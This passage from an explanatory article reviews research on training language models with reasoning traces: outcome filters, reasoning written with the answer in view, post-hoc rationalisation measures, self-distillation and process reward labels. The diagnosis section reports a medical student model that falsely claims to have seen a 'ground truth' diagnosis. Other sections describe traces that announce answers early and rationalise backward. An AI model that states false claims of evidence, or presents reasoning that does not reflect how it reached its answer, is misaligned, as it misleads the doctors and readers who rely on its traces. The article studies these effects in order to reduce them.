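This result needs some caution because each competition has only 30 problems and the AIME difference amounts to two of them. The unfiltered set was also more than twice as large, and the researchers didn't compare the correct traces with 421 traces chosen at random. The model had scored 73.3% on AIME25 before any of this training, so both sets lowered its accuracy on that test, though the full set lowered it less.

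Still, the filter inevitably loses some hard problems. Suppose a model solves one problem 80% of the time and another 5% of the time, and a developer samples 16 traces for each. On average, the filter keeps 12.8 traces for the easy problem and 0.8 for the hard one, with a 44% chance of keeping none for the hard one. If a dataset starts with equal numbers of these easy and hard problems, it ends up with 16 times as many easy traces, and the few hard traces are the most likely to be unsound. Developers can offset the imbalance by sampling more traces for hard problems or capping the number they keep for easy ones, but neither method improves the reasoning in the hard traces that pass the filter.

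Yu and colleagues found that adding wrong traces helped less as the number of correct traces grew. With only 512 correct traces, adding five wrong ones for each raised a small model's average score from 20.4% to 26.4%.

All these comparisons scored the trained models' final answers. They don't settle whether filtering makes a model's steps sounder, and the grade-school experiment is a good reason not to assume that better answers come with sounder steps. Bhambri and colleagues trained small models on correct answers paired with either correct or incorrect traces, and measured both the answers and the traces the models produced. Training on correct traces gave the best answers on only one of three question-answering datasets, but it made the models' own traces more accurate. A developer who cares only about answers might reasonably skip the filter, but one who wants people to read the steps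 has more reason to worry about which traces are used for training.

Training can also use part of a trace with a wrong answer. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) worked with coding agents, whose failed attempts often contain useful work. Discarding every failed attempt increased the share of software problems the agents solved by 2.4%. They then kept the failures and had another model judge each step. The student read the bad steps as context but didn't train to reproduce them, so it could learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them. This increased the share by 3.7%, but it required a model to judge every step, which the outcome filter doesn't.

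## Reasoning written with the answer in view

An outcome filter keeps nothing from problems a model never solves, so developers often show the model the correct answer and ask for reasoning that reaches it. This reasoning nearly always passes the filter, but training on it can make the model much less accurate.

### The second attempt in STaR

Zelikman and colleagues called their version "rationalization". One worked example in the prompt asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, marks "grocery cart" as correct, and gives reasoning that leads to that answer. The model then sees a question it answered incorrectly, with the correct option marked the same way, and writes reasoning that leads to that option. The researchers left the mark out of the training data, so the model trained as if it had found the reasoning unaided.

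This helped at the time. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.5%, although only 8.5% of the training questions came from second attempts. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after a single round. On GSM8K, where second attempts succeeded on only 1.2% of the questions, it rose from 10.1% to 10.7%. The researchers also sampled more randomly to get more traces, but this produced more correct answers with bad reasoning, and worse models.

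Developers still have models write reasoning with the answer in view. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) describes giving Gemini 3 Flash the correct options for 3,578 exam questions, along with reference passages, and telling it to explain step by step why each option is correct. A smaller model then trained on the explanations.

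### Two ways to sample a correct trace

A trace can be treated as a latent variable, meaning something unobserved that links the question to the answer. Let x be the question, z a trace and y the correct answer. The model's chance of answering correctly is a sum over every trace it might write:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

By Bayes' rule, the traces behind its correct answers have the distribution

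p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)

The posterior p(z | x, y) is the distribution of reasoning traces z given the question x and the answer y. Generating traces without showing the model the answer, then keeping only those that reach y, yields each trace in proportion to p(z | x) p(y | x, z). This samples from the posterior exactly, but slowly. If the prompt contains the answer, the model samples from a different distribution, q(z | x, y), which depends on how it responds to seeing the answer.

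Suppose a model given the problem about Beth's cookies writes a sound trace 30% of the time, the unsound "4 + 2 = 6" 5% of the time, and a trace with a wrong answer the rest of the time. After filtering for the correct answer, 86% of the remaining traces are sound. If the same model is told that the answer is 6, suppose it writes the sound trace 40% of the time and just picks numbers that make 6 the other 60%. Every trace then passes the filter, but only 40% are sound.

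In principle, a developer can correct for this by weighting each trace by p(z | x) / q(z | x, y). The sound trace gets a weight of 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 and the bad one 0.05/0.60 ≈ 0.083, which restores the original ratio of six to one. But this works poorly for long traces. If the hint makes each token 1% more likely on average, the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens, so a few traces would dominate the training.

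Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, explain why the posterior is the right target. If the trace settles the answer, the change in parameters that makes the correct answer more likely is

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x, y) ∇ log p(z | x)

So a developer who wants more correct answers should train on traces from the posterior. Their method, TRICE, uses a hint only to get started:

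1. The model writes one trace for each question, and may see the answer while doing so. The developer stores these traces.
2. At each training step, the current model tries some of the questions again without the answer.
3. If a new trace is correct, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored one stays.
4. The model trains on the stored traces that reach the correct answer.

The hinted trace therefore disappears the first time the model solves the question by itself, which takes 1/p(y | x) attempts on average. That is two attempts for a question it solves half the time and 50 for one it solves 2% of the time. Hinted traces therefore last longest on the hardest questions.

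TRICE can also learn from failures. If the model solves about 80% of questions, a new correct trace gets a weight of 0.2. After a failed attempt, the model trains on the stored trace at full weight and away from the failed one at a weight of 0.8. On GSM8K and a varied set of reasoning tasks, TRICE usually improved accuracy on new questions more than STaR did. Phan and colleagues describe STaR as a biased version of the same procedure that gives too little weight to hard questions when its second attempts fail.

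*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* instead trains a model to sample directly from the posterior, using a form of reinforcement learning that rewards diversity.

All this theory is about making correct answers more likely, and the posterior still includes "4 + 2 = 6" whenever the model would have written it. The theory also doesn't predict how much harm the wrong distribution does.

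### Same problems, same model, same filter

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the harm of training on reasoning written with the answer in view in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, solve maths problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem, while the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. They kept the 935 problems for which both prompts produced a correct reasoning trace, then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of traces in the same way.

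| Test | Trained on answer-blind traces | Trained on answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Minerva, university-level science | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |

These are averages over three training runs. Within MATH-500, the two models did equally well on the easiest problems, but the gap was about 20 points on the two hardest levels combined. Before this training, the model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on answer-blind traces had not improved it, and training on answer-conditioned traces had lowered its score.

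Answer-conditioned traces were shorter, but this does not appear to explain the loss. When the researchers cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, a model trained on the shortened traces still scored 95.0%.

The model trained on answer-conditioned traces failed to produce an answer within its 32,768-token limit on 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other model. On problems where both models finished, it was still 9.5 points less accurate. Although its training traces were short, it wrote longer ones at test time, apparently because it hadn't learned how to find an answer without being given it first.

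Unlike the first prompt, the second revealed the answer and asked the model to reach it. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers kept the answer visible and changed the instruction.

| Instruction, with the answer visible | MATH-500 accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Write reasoning that reaches the answer | 78.9% |
| Derive the answer from scratch and state it only at the end | 90.7% |
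| A neutral instruction, "final-check" | 93.7% |
| A neutral instruction, "out-of-band" | 94.3% |

So most of the harm came from asking the model to justify the answer. Telling it to derive first recovered almost three-quarters of the loss, and the neutral instructions recovered nearly all of it. The remaining harm from seeing the answer may be slightly larger than the table shows, because the neutral versions used a slightly different training setup, and one answer-blind run with that setup scored 96.2%.

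### The early answer

Lee and colleagues looked for signs of this justification by measuring the answer-first rate, the share of traces that state the correct answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. The rate was 26.6% for answer-blind traces, 47.4% for traces that had to reach a given answer, and 36.0% with the derive-first instruction.

The two trained models learned to state their final answers early. On MATH-500, without being shown the answers, they did so within the first 20% of the trace in 36.5% and 48.7% of traces. Part of the gap between them comes from length, since the first 20% of a longer trace covers more text. Measured over a fixed number of characters, on problems that both models got right, the gap shrank to between 2 and 4 points.

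The researchers then split the 935 answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that didn't, and trained a separate model on each group. The first scored 64.2% and the second 86.2%. Models trained on answer-blind traces for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so a difference in the problems can't explain the result. (The gap between the first two models was smaller in two further runs, at 13 and 18 points.)

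Next, they deleted only the line in each of the 438 traces where the correct answer first appeared, typically about 1.4% of the text. Training on the edited traces gave 88.8% instead of 64.2%, which closed 83% of the gap with the answer-blind model.

Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to rationalising backwards from the answer. The deletion suggests a narrower explanation, that most of the harm comes from teaching a model to announce an answer before it can know it. If the remaining 98.6% of each trace was backward reasoning, it did fairly little damage once the early answer was gone. Some harm remained after the deletion, though, and the results don't show whether the other lines were sound, because the researchers scored only final answers.

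### Predicting the loss

A developer can measure the answer-first rate before training. For eight reasoning models, Lee and colleagues calculated how much the rate rose when the model saw the answer, then trained each model on traces written with and without the answer in view. The rise correlated with the loss of accuracy at 0.96. The rate did not rise for one DeepSeek model, which lost 1.2 points of accuracy, while it rose 26.2 points for Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 29.8. The researchers predicted the loss in advance for four of the models. Their closest prediction was 17.4 points for a Nemotron model, which lost 17.6.

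Eight models is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. The researchers also left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest rise. Both of its trained versions broke down and solved under 5% of problems, so the comparison was meaningless.

The loss also appeared with other data. Models trained on answer-conditioned programs, all of which passed their tests, scored 9 to 10 points lower on two coding benchmarks. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points when trained on traces from Nemotron models and 10.2 points when trained on traces from GLM models. Qwen3-1.7B lost an average of 6.9 points over three runs when trained on traces from a larger Qwen3 model, but the results varied, with losses of 16.8 and 4.0 points in two runs and a gain of 0.2 in the other.

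There was no clear effect on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the answer-blind model scored 37.6% and the answer-conditioned model 40.2%. On MMLU, which covers many subjects, they scored 54.8% and 54.0%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the format of the tests, which ask a model to select an option and require little derivation. That seems plausible for MMLU but less so for GPQA-Diamond, where many questions take several steps of calculation. Another possible explanation is that training on maths problems mainly affects how a model writes about maths.

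The main experiment is also limited to problems that the model had solved without help, where hints are unnecessary. A smaller experiment comes closer to STaR. The researchers added hinted traces for the problems the model had failed to its correct answer-blind traces. The hinted traces made up 45.8% of the combined set, and accuracy on MATH-500 was 91.2%, compared with 95.2% without them. For a DeepSeek model with more room to improve, hinted traces made up 27.6% of the set and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. So for these two models, leaving out the failed problems worked better than adding hinted traces for them.

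### Telling the model to hide the answer

If stating the answer early does the harm, a developer might forbid it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such a ban in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They used open-ended questions, where the answer A is a full written response to a user's query Q, and measured in three ways how strongly a reasoning trace R depends on A.

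Lexical anchoring measures how much of the answer's vocabulary appears in the trace:

Σ idf(w) × min(tf_R(w), tf_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) × tf_A(w)

The sums run over content words w that appear in the answer but not in the question. The terms tf_R and tf_A count how often w appears in the trace and in the answer, and idf gives rare words more weight.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token:

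(1/|R|) Σ [ H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far) ]

Here H is entropy and |R| is the number of tokens in the trace. If the model's uncertainty averages 1.2 bits without the answer and 0.9 bits with it, the score is 0.3. A trace can score highly on this measure even if it contains no words from the answer.

Probabilistic anchoring measures how much easier the answer is to predict from the trace:

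[ ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q) ] / −ℓ(A | Q)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the researchers limit the result to between 0 and 1. If ℓ is −2 without the trace and −0.5 with it, the score is 0.75. This measure needs care, because good reasoning also makes the answer predictable. A sound trace for the cookie problem would score close to 1. It is more informative for long responses, which no reasonable trace would determine word for word.

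The researchers compared a plain request for reasoning with two prompts that told the model to conceal the answer, one more threatening than the other. They also tested their own method, described below. The anchoring scores in the table share a scale on which lower is better, and the last two columns show how well Qwen3-8B performed after training on each kind of trace.

| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | ArenaHard | AIME 2025 |
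|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 33.3% |
| "Do not reveal the answer until the end" | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 35.0% |
| Stronger warning | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 33.3% |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 56.3 | 40.0% |

Forbidding the answer slightly reduced how much of it appeared in the trace but made the choice of each token depend on it more. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and can't stop. The proposed explanation is that a model has to keep checking what it writes against the answer to avoid giving it away, but the researchers didn't look inside the model to test this. The trained models improved a little on ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests, but got worse at conversations with several turns. With the stronger warning, Qwen3-8B's score on these conversations fell from 38.2 to 33.0.

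This seems to conflict with the result from Lee and colleagues, whose derive-first instruction also told the model not to state the answer until the end and recovered most of the loss. The two instructions differ in that Lee and colleagues also asked for a derivation from scratch. The kind of answer probably matters too. A maths answer is a single number that a model can fairly easily keep out of the early lines, which removes most of the damage. A full written response affects what the trace should cover, in what order and with what emphasis, so a model can follow it closely without quoting it.

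Peng and colleagues' own method keeps the answer visible throughout and doesn't ask the model to hide anything. The model first writes a skeleton, a list of steps that each have one of eight tags, such as "planning", "inference" or "backtrack", and a short description that leaves out results ("calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5"). It then follows the skeleton to write the full trace. All three anchoring scores fell by more than a fifth. Fine-tuning a teacher model to write skeletons reliably raised Qwen3-8B's scores further, to 59.5 on ArenaHard and 44.2% on AIME, though some of that extra gain may come from a better teacher.

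All of these methods lowered accuracy on hard mathematics. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on AIME 2025 before this training, and the best trained version scored about 26 points lower. Peng and colleagues attribute some of the drop to the training data, which contained little competition-level mathematics. They didn't report an AIME score for a model trained on traces written for the same questions without the answer, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from showing the answer.

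A smaller comparison on ArenaHard included answer-blind traces. Picking the best of three answer-blind attempts gave 46.7, compared with 44.0 for the plain request with the answer visible and 48.2 for the skeleton method. Answer-conditioned traces can therefore beat answer-blind ones on open-ended tasks, but the plain request was not enough.

### A diagnosis nobody gave

In medicine, a student model can learn to claim that it has seen the answer. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) gave an eight-billion-parameter teacher model 18,388 case reports with their confirmed diagnoses and told it not to use the diagnosis explicitly until the end. In the case of an 18-year-old with mild muscle weakness, the teacher listed the symptoms and then wrote "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy".

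A student model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on these traces and then diagnosed 2,000 new cases from the reports alone. In 33.9% of them, it stated a disease as the ground truth, although it had no access to the diagnosis. It named the wrong disease in 89.1% of these cases and usually gave that disease as its final diagnosis. Its accuracy was 2.7% when it cited a false ground truth and 20.5% when it cited none. The cases with false citations were also harder, since a student trained without such phrases got only 10.6% of them right.

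That second student trained on the same traces with every "ground truth" phrase deleted. It almost never wrote such a phrase, and its overall accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 17.2% for the first student and 15.5% for the teacher. Deleting the phrases helped much less than deleting the answer line did in the maths experiment, perhaps because the task was so hard for models of this size. All three did worse than a simple keyword search, which returned the diagnosis of the most similar training case and was right 39% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained each student only once, and trained none on traces written without seeing the diagnosis, so the study shows that the phrases did harm but not whether showing the teacher the diagnosis was worthwhile.

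For someone reading the traces, the false claims matter more than the 2.4 points of accuracy. A doctor who reads that the ground truth is a particular disease would reasonably assume the model had access to a confirmed diagnosis.

### Using the answer to score instead of write

Much of the research in 2026 uses the answer differently. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which a single model serves as both teacher and student. The student receives only the problem and generates an attempt. The teacher also receives the correct answer or a worked solution, but it generates no text. It gives a probability for every possible next token at each point in the student's attempt, and the student trains to match those probabilities.

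This avoids part of the mismatch, because the text comes from the distribution the student will use later, but the feedback still depends on the answer. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) measured this dependence by replacing the correct answer in the teacher's prompt with a random wrong one and letting the teacher write a full trace. Teachers given an answer reached the planted one four to five times as often as teachers guided by a learned prompt without the answer. Their students gained only 0.3 points in maths, while the other teachers' students gained 8.1.

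Other experiments report larger gains, but the answer may not cause them. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with several kinds of reference in the teacher's prompt, and also with no reference. The table shows how much accuracy rose on new problems from the same collection.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Gain in points |
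|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.67 |
| The correct answer | 2.41 |
| A polished solution | 3.10 |
| A full reasoning trace | 2.38 |

The model made more than half of the best gain without any reference, and giving it a wrong answer worked almost as well as giving it none. The extra 1.3 points from a polished solution weren't statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of reference tested. Halfway through training, a second model, SmolLM3-3B, had gained 2.0 points more with a full trace than with no reference, but by the end all its versions scored lower than when they started.

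A student can improve without a reference because the teacher is set to reason at length before answering, while the student answers directly. Training the student to match the teacher seems to strengthen reasoning abilities the model already had.

When Zhang, Chow and colleagues had the student write long reasoning traces during training as well, the gains turned into losses for all three kinds of reference they tried. The change also limited training to the opening of each attempt, so the long traces may not be the only cause. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, similarly reports that the same extra information helps instruction-tuned models but harms reasoning models. It concludes that information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

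One proposed explanation is that a teacher given the answer writes without hesitation, so the student learns to stop checking its work. Zhang, Chow and colleagues found that teachers lowered the probability of words such as "wait" and "but". However, this happened both in the setup that produced gains and in the one that produced losses, so it can't explain the difference.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, showed the teacher an earlier attempt at the problem and feedback on that attempt, such as the fact that it was wrong, instead of the answer. Training Qwen3-8B to match this teacher on its own attempts raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 84.1% to 91.9%. The researchers also had the model rewrite its successful attempts as clean solutions and trained on those directly, which lowered accuracy to 76.9%. They suspect that the rewritten solutions did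 harm because the model had written them in a context that the student never sees. If so, any information that the writer has and the student lacks, not just the answer, could cause the problem that Lee and colleagues found.

### When a hint may still be worth giving

Hints seem most useful for a model that fails most problems. STaR's largest gain from them was on two-digit addition, which the model could hardly do. Lee and colleagues studied models that already solved most of MATH-500, so their accuracy could fall much further than it could rise. Even then, training on answer-conditioned traces didn't always lower accuracy. One DeepSeek model rose from 79.6% to 82.4% with them, though it reached 89.7% with answer-blind traces.

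Answer-blind traces also may not have sounder steps on the hardest problems than traces written with the answer in view. As the earlier calculation showed, when sound traces are rare, most of the traces that pass an outcome filter can be unsound. A competent model that knows the answer could use it to catch its own mistakes and write a better derivation. Nobody graded the steps of both kinds of trace in these experiments, so the results can't show whether this happens.

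Hints can also make a student's answer depend more on its trace. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, had a teacher write explanations for known answers, favouring words that became more likely once it saw the answer. On one set of yes-or-no questions, people judged that 63% of these explanations supported the answer, compared with 48% from ordinary generation. Wang and colleagues also had the teacher write explanations for wrong answers, and trained the student to give the matching wrong answer after each one. Students trained this way were about as accurate as the others, and their explanations better predicted their answers. The method strengthens the link between answer and explanation that Peng and colleagues tried to weaken. This makes sense when a student's explanations ought to match its answers, but it doesn't make the explanations true.

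For mathematics and code, a developer has good reason to use answer-blind traces wherever the model succeeds at least occasionally. For problems the model never solves, the wording of the request matters a great deal. With the answer visible, Lee and colleagues' model lost the least accuracy under the neutral instructions and somewhat more when asked for a derivation first. Deleting the line that first states the answer also recovered most of the loss. Measuring the answer-first rate on a few hundred traces beforehand takes little work and would show whether a particular model is likely to have the problem.

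## Step labels computed from later success

Unlike an outcome filter, rollout labels can distinguish between the steps of a single trace. To label a step, a model completes the solution several times from that point, and only the final answers are checked for correctness.

### Eight attempts from the same step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, set out the version that most later work follows. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A model called the completer writes K continuations from the step, and the step then gets one of two labels:

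soft label = (number of continuations that end correctly) / K

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation ends correctly, and 0 otherwise

They used K = 8 and hard labels to build a training set of about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to competition problems.

Suppose a model working on the problem about Beth's cookies writes "8 dozen is 86 cookies". In five of the eight continuations, the completer divides 86 by 16 and gets a wrong answer. In the other three, it finds that 86 cookies don't divide evenly among 16 people, redoes the multiplication and gets the correct answer, 6. The soft label is 3/8, or 0.375. The hard label is 1, which trains the reward model to score "8 dozen is 86 cookies" as a correct step.

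Suppose a solution to an olympiad geometry problem starts by proving that four points lie on one circle. The step is correct, and the rest of the solution needs it, but the completer can't complete the solution from there and gets a wrong answer all eight times. Both labels are 0, so the reward model learns to score the step as a mistake.

Bad luck can also produce a zero. A completer that succeeds from some step 5% of the time has about a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row. With 64 continuations, it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. But a wrong step that the completer repairs 5% of the time then also has a 96% chance of getting a hard label of 1.

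Wang, Li and colleagues judged 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand and compared their judgements with the hard labels. With four continuations per step, the labels were right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell with more than four, and they suspected this was because more wrong steps were getting credit. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human judgements as the number of continuations grew, but reward models trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

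### The quantity that rollouts estimate

With enough continuations, the soft label approaches a definite quantity, which reinforcement learning researchers call the value of a position:

V = Pr(correct final answer | the question, the steps so far, this completer continues)

If V is 0.5, the standard error of a soft label is about 0.18 with eight continuations and about 0.018 with 800. More continuations shrink this sampling error, but V still doesn't measure whether the step is correct. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which model continues from it, whereas V does. If a stronger model reaches the right answer to the geometry problem in six of eight continuations, the same step's soft label rises from 0 to 0.75. The stronger model will probably also correct the "86 cookies"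 mistake more often, which raises the label of a wrong step.

Better completers may therefore not produce better labels. Xie and colleagues found that hard labels from seven completers matched human labels from PRM800K on only 61% to 67% of steps. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, slightly less than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. The 86% that Wang, Li and colleagues found comes from much easier problems.

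The labels also depend on the completer's training data. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed the questions they were labelling from that data, the labels matched the human judgements much less closely. They concluded that a completer's training data should include the questions to be labelled.

### Two tests that rank the labels in opposite orders

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, ran the most informative comparison of rollout labels with the alternatives. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on step labels from different sources and tested each resulting process reward model (PRM) in two ways.

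The first was ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest wrong step. A PRM has to find that step, or accept the solution if it has no mistakes. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with mistakes and its accuracy on those without, averaged over four groups of problems. In the other test, the PRM picks one of eight solutions to each problem. Its score is the share of picks with the correct final answer, averaged over seven sets of questions.

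| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Locating errors (ProcessBench) | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The new rollouts and the model judge were used to label the same solutions, so the six-point gap between their ProcessBench scores comes from the labels alone. Human labels did much better than either, despite having less than a third of the data and covering only one of the four groups of problems.

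The order reversed when the PRMs picked solutions. That result is weaker than it looks, because only one point separates the new rollouts from the human labels, and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, better than any of these PRMs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the test, which scores only the final answer. A PRM that correctly gives a low score to a solution with bad reasoning and a right answer may pick one with a wrong answer and be marked wrong.

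Wang, Li and colleagues had reported a similar result. A PRM trained on their rollout labels was better at picking solutions to competition problems than one trained on PRM800K. They offered two other explanations: PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those their PRM had to rank, and their own dataset was four times larger. Both could also explain part of the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found.

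The gap on ProcessBench depends heavily on difficulty. On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on the new rollout labels scored 74.0 and the one trained on human labels scored 68.2. On Omni-MATH, the hardest group, they scored 19.8 and 44.3, and the rollout-trained PRM located only 12% of the mistakes and accepted only 54% of the sound solutions. This fits the two invented cases above. A PRM trained on rollouts can learn to accept mistakes that the completer repairs and to reject correct steps from which the completer can't reach the right answer. Such correct steps should be more common in hard problems.

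### Right answers with wrong steps

Solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step are probably the hardest to label correctly with rollouts. The writer of such a solution has already continued from the wrong step to the right answer. If the completer resembles the writer, at least one of eight new continuations will probably do the same, which gives the wrong step a hard label of 1.

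ProcessBench includes 521 of these solutions, 259 of them for Omni-MATH problems and only 7 for grade-school ones. The table shows how often several PRMs located the mistake.

| PRM | Omni-MATH | Average of four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd data | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Math-Shepherd's own PRM | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| EurusPRM, trained without step labels | 20.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | 28.2% | 38.2% |
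| Zhang and colleagues' released PRM, 7 billion parameters | 56.0% | 53.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues' released PRM, 72 billion parameters | 64.5% | 58.1% |

The two Qwen models in the table started from the same network. The one trained on human labels found about ten times as many mistakes as the other, but still missed most of them. EurusPRM's figures need some caution because it also reported a mistake in about 80% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions.

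Zhang and colleagues also looked at where PRMs gave their lowest scores, since a single very low score can decide a whole solution's rating. For four of the PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually states the answer, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that these PRMs had drifted towards scoring outcomes.

When a process reward model (PRM) is trained on rollouts, the final step's label records only whether the answer is right, because there is nothing left to continue. Zhang and colleagues found that these PRMs picked solutions best when they used the final step's score alone, which amounts to using the PRMs as outcome reward models (ORMs). PRMs trained on human or model judgements did better with the product of all the step scores or the lowest one.

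### Keeping the labels that a judge confirms

To improve the labels, Zhang and colleagues had a larger Qwen model look for the first wrong step in each solution. They kept a solution only if this judge's label and the rollout labels marked the same step as the first error. About 40% of the 860,000 samples passed. A PRM trained on them located errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and far better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

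They then filtered three million samples down to 1.5 million and trained the two PRMs they released. These scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench, compared with only 61.2 for the judge. The smaller PRM reached 67.6% when picking from eight solutions, finally beating the majority vote. A PRM can apparently learn more from cases where two flawed methods agree than from either method alone, presumably because the methods tend to make different mistakes.

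Hard and soft labels performed about equally well before the filtering, but hard labels did much better after it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that soft labels train a PRM to score correct steps too low, since a correct step on a difficult problem may get a label well below 1.

She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, achieved nearly as good a result using human labels. They had a larger model analyse each step in PRM800K and then judge it, and kept the analyses whose verdict matched the human label. A PRM trained to write such analyses scored 65.2. Further training to prefer analyses with correct verdicts raised this to 70.4, compared with 56.5 for the Qwen model trained directly on the labels. The selection filters analyses by outcome, checking only the verdict, so an analysis can reject a bad step for a bad reason and still be kept.

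### Step scores from a model trained on outcomes

Rollouts take a lot of computation. A solution with ten steps needs 80 continuations. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) estimate that training a PRM on rollouts takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM. They train only an ORM and get step scores from it by defining its output in an unusual way.

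The developer starts with two copies of a language model. One stays fixed as the reference, π_ref, and the other, π, is trained. The score of a complete solution y is

r(y) = β log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where β is a positive constant. Training raises r for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for the rest. A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the parts, so the logarithm splits r into a sum with one term per step:

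r_t = β log [ π(step t | earlier steps) / π_ref(step t | earlier steps) ]

This is the implicit process reward. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.05. At that value, a step whose probability has risen from 2% to 5% scores 0.05 × ln 2.5, or about +0.046, and one whose probability has fallen from 2% to 0.5% scores about −0.069.

To interpret these numbers, let q_t be the sum of the scores up to step t. Yuan and colleagues prove that

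q_t = β log E[ exp( r(y) / β ) ]

where E averages over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. For very large β this becomes the ordinary average of r over the continuations, like a soft label. As β approaches zero it becomes the score of the best continuation, like a hard label. The implicit reward r_t is the change in q from one step to the next. So the method estimates a kind of value without sampling any continuations.

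The equation holds for any two language models, trained or not, because probabilities sum to one. It therefore doesn't guarantee that q_t is related to correct answers. For that, r must separate right from wrong answers across all the continuations the reference model might write, including ones unlike the training data. Even if r does this perfectly, q_t still describes later success, not whether the step itself is correct. The step "4 + 2 = 6, so each person eats 6 cookies" leads to the right answer, so training the ORM on that solution makes the step more probable and raises its score.

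The method works well for picking solutions. Yuan and colleagues trained several versions on 33,000 maths questions with eight solutions each, and the best one picked correct answers 50.4% of the time. A PRM trained on rollout labels for the same questions did so 47.8% of the time. Adding those rollout labels to an implicit PRM in a second round of training made no difference, though Yuan and colleagues warn that noisy labels or their choice of algorithm could be the reason. Locating errors is harder for these models. Both versions of EurusPRM, which use this method, scored about 31 on ProcessBench.

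PRIME (2025) uses implicit rewards in reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the answers, and the reward model trains on the results straight away. PRIME then combines the reward model's token scores with the outcome reward to calculate each solution's advantage.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME's training formula works only with outcomes that are either right or wrong, and that scoring single tokens adds noise in tasks with many turns, where scoring whole steps worked better. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that token scores can fit the training data well but generalise poorly.

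### Does denoising remove the circularity?

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to clean up rollout labels. They deal with different problems, and some address only sampling error.

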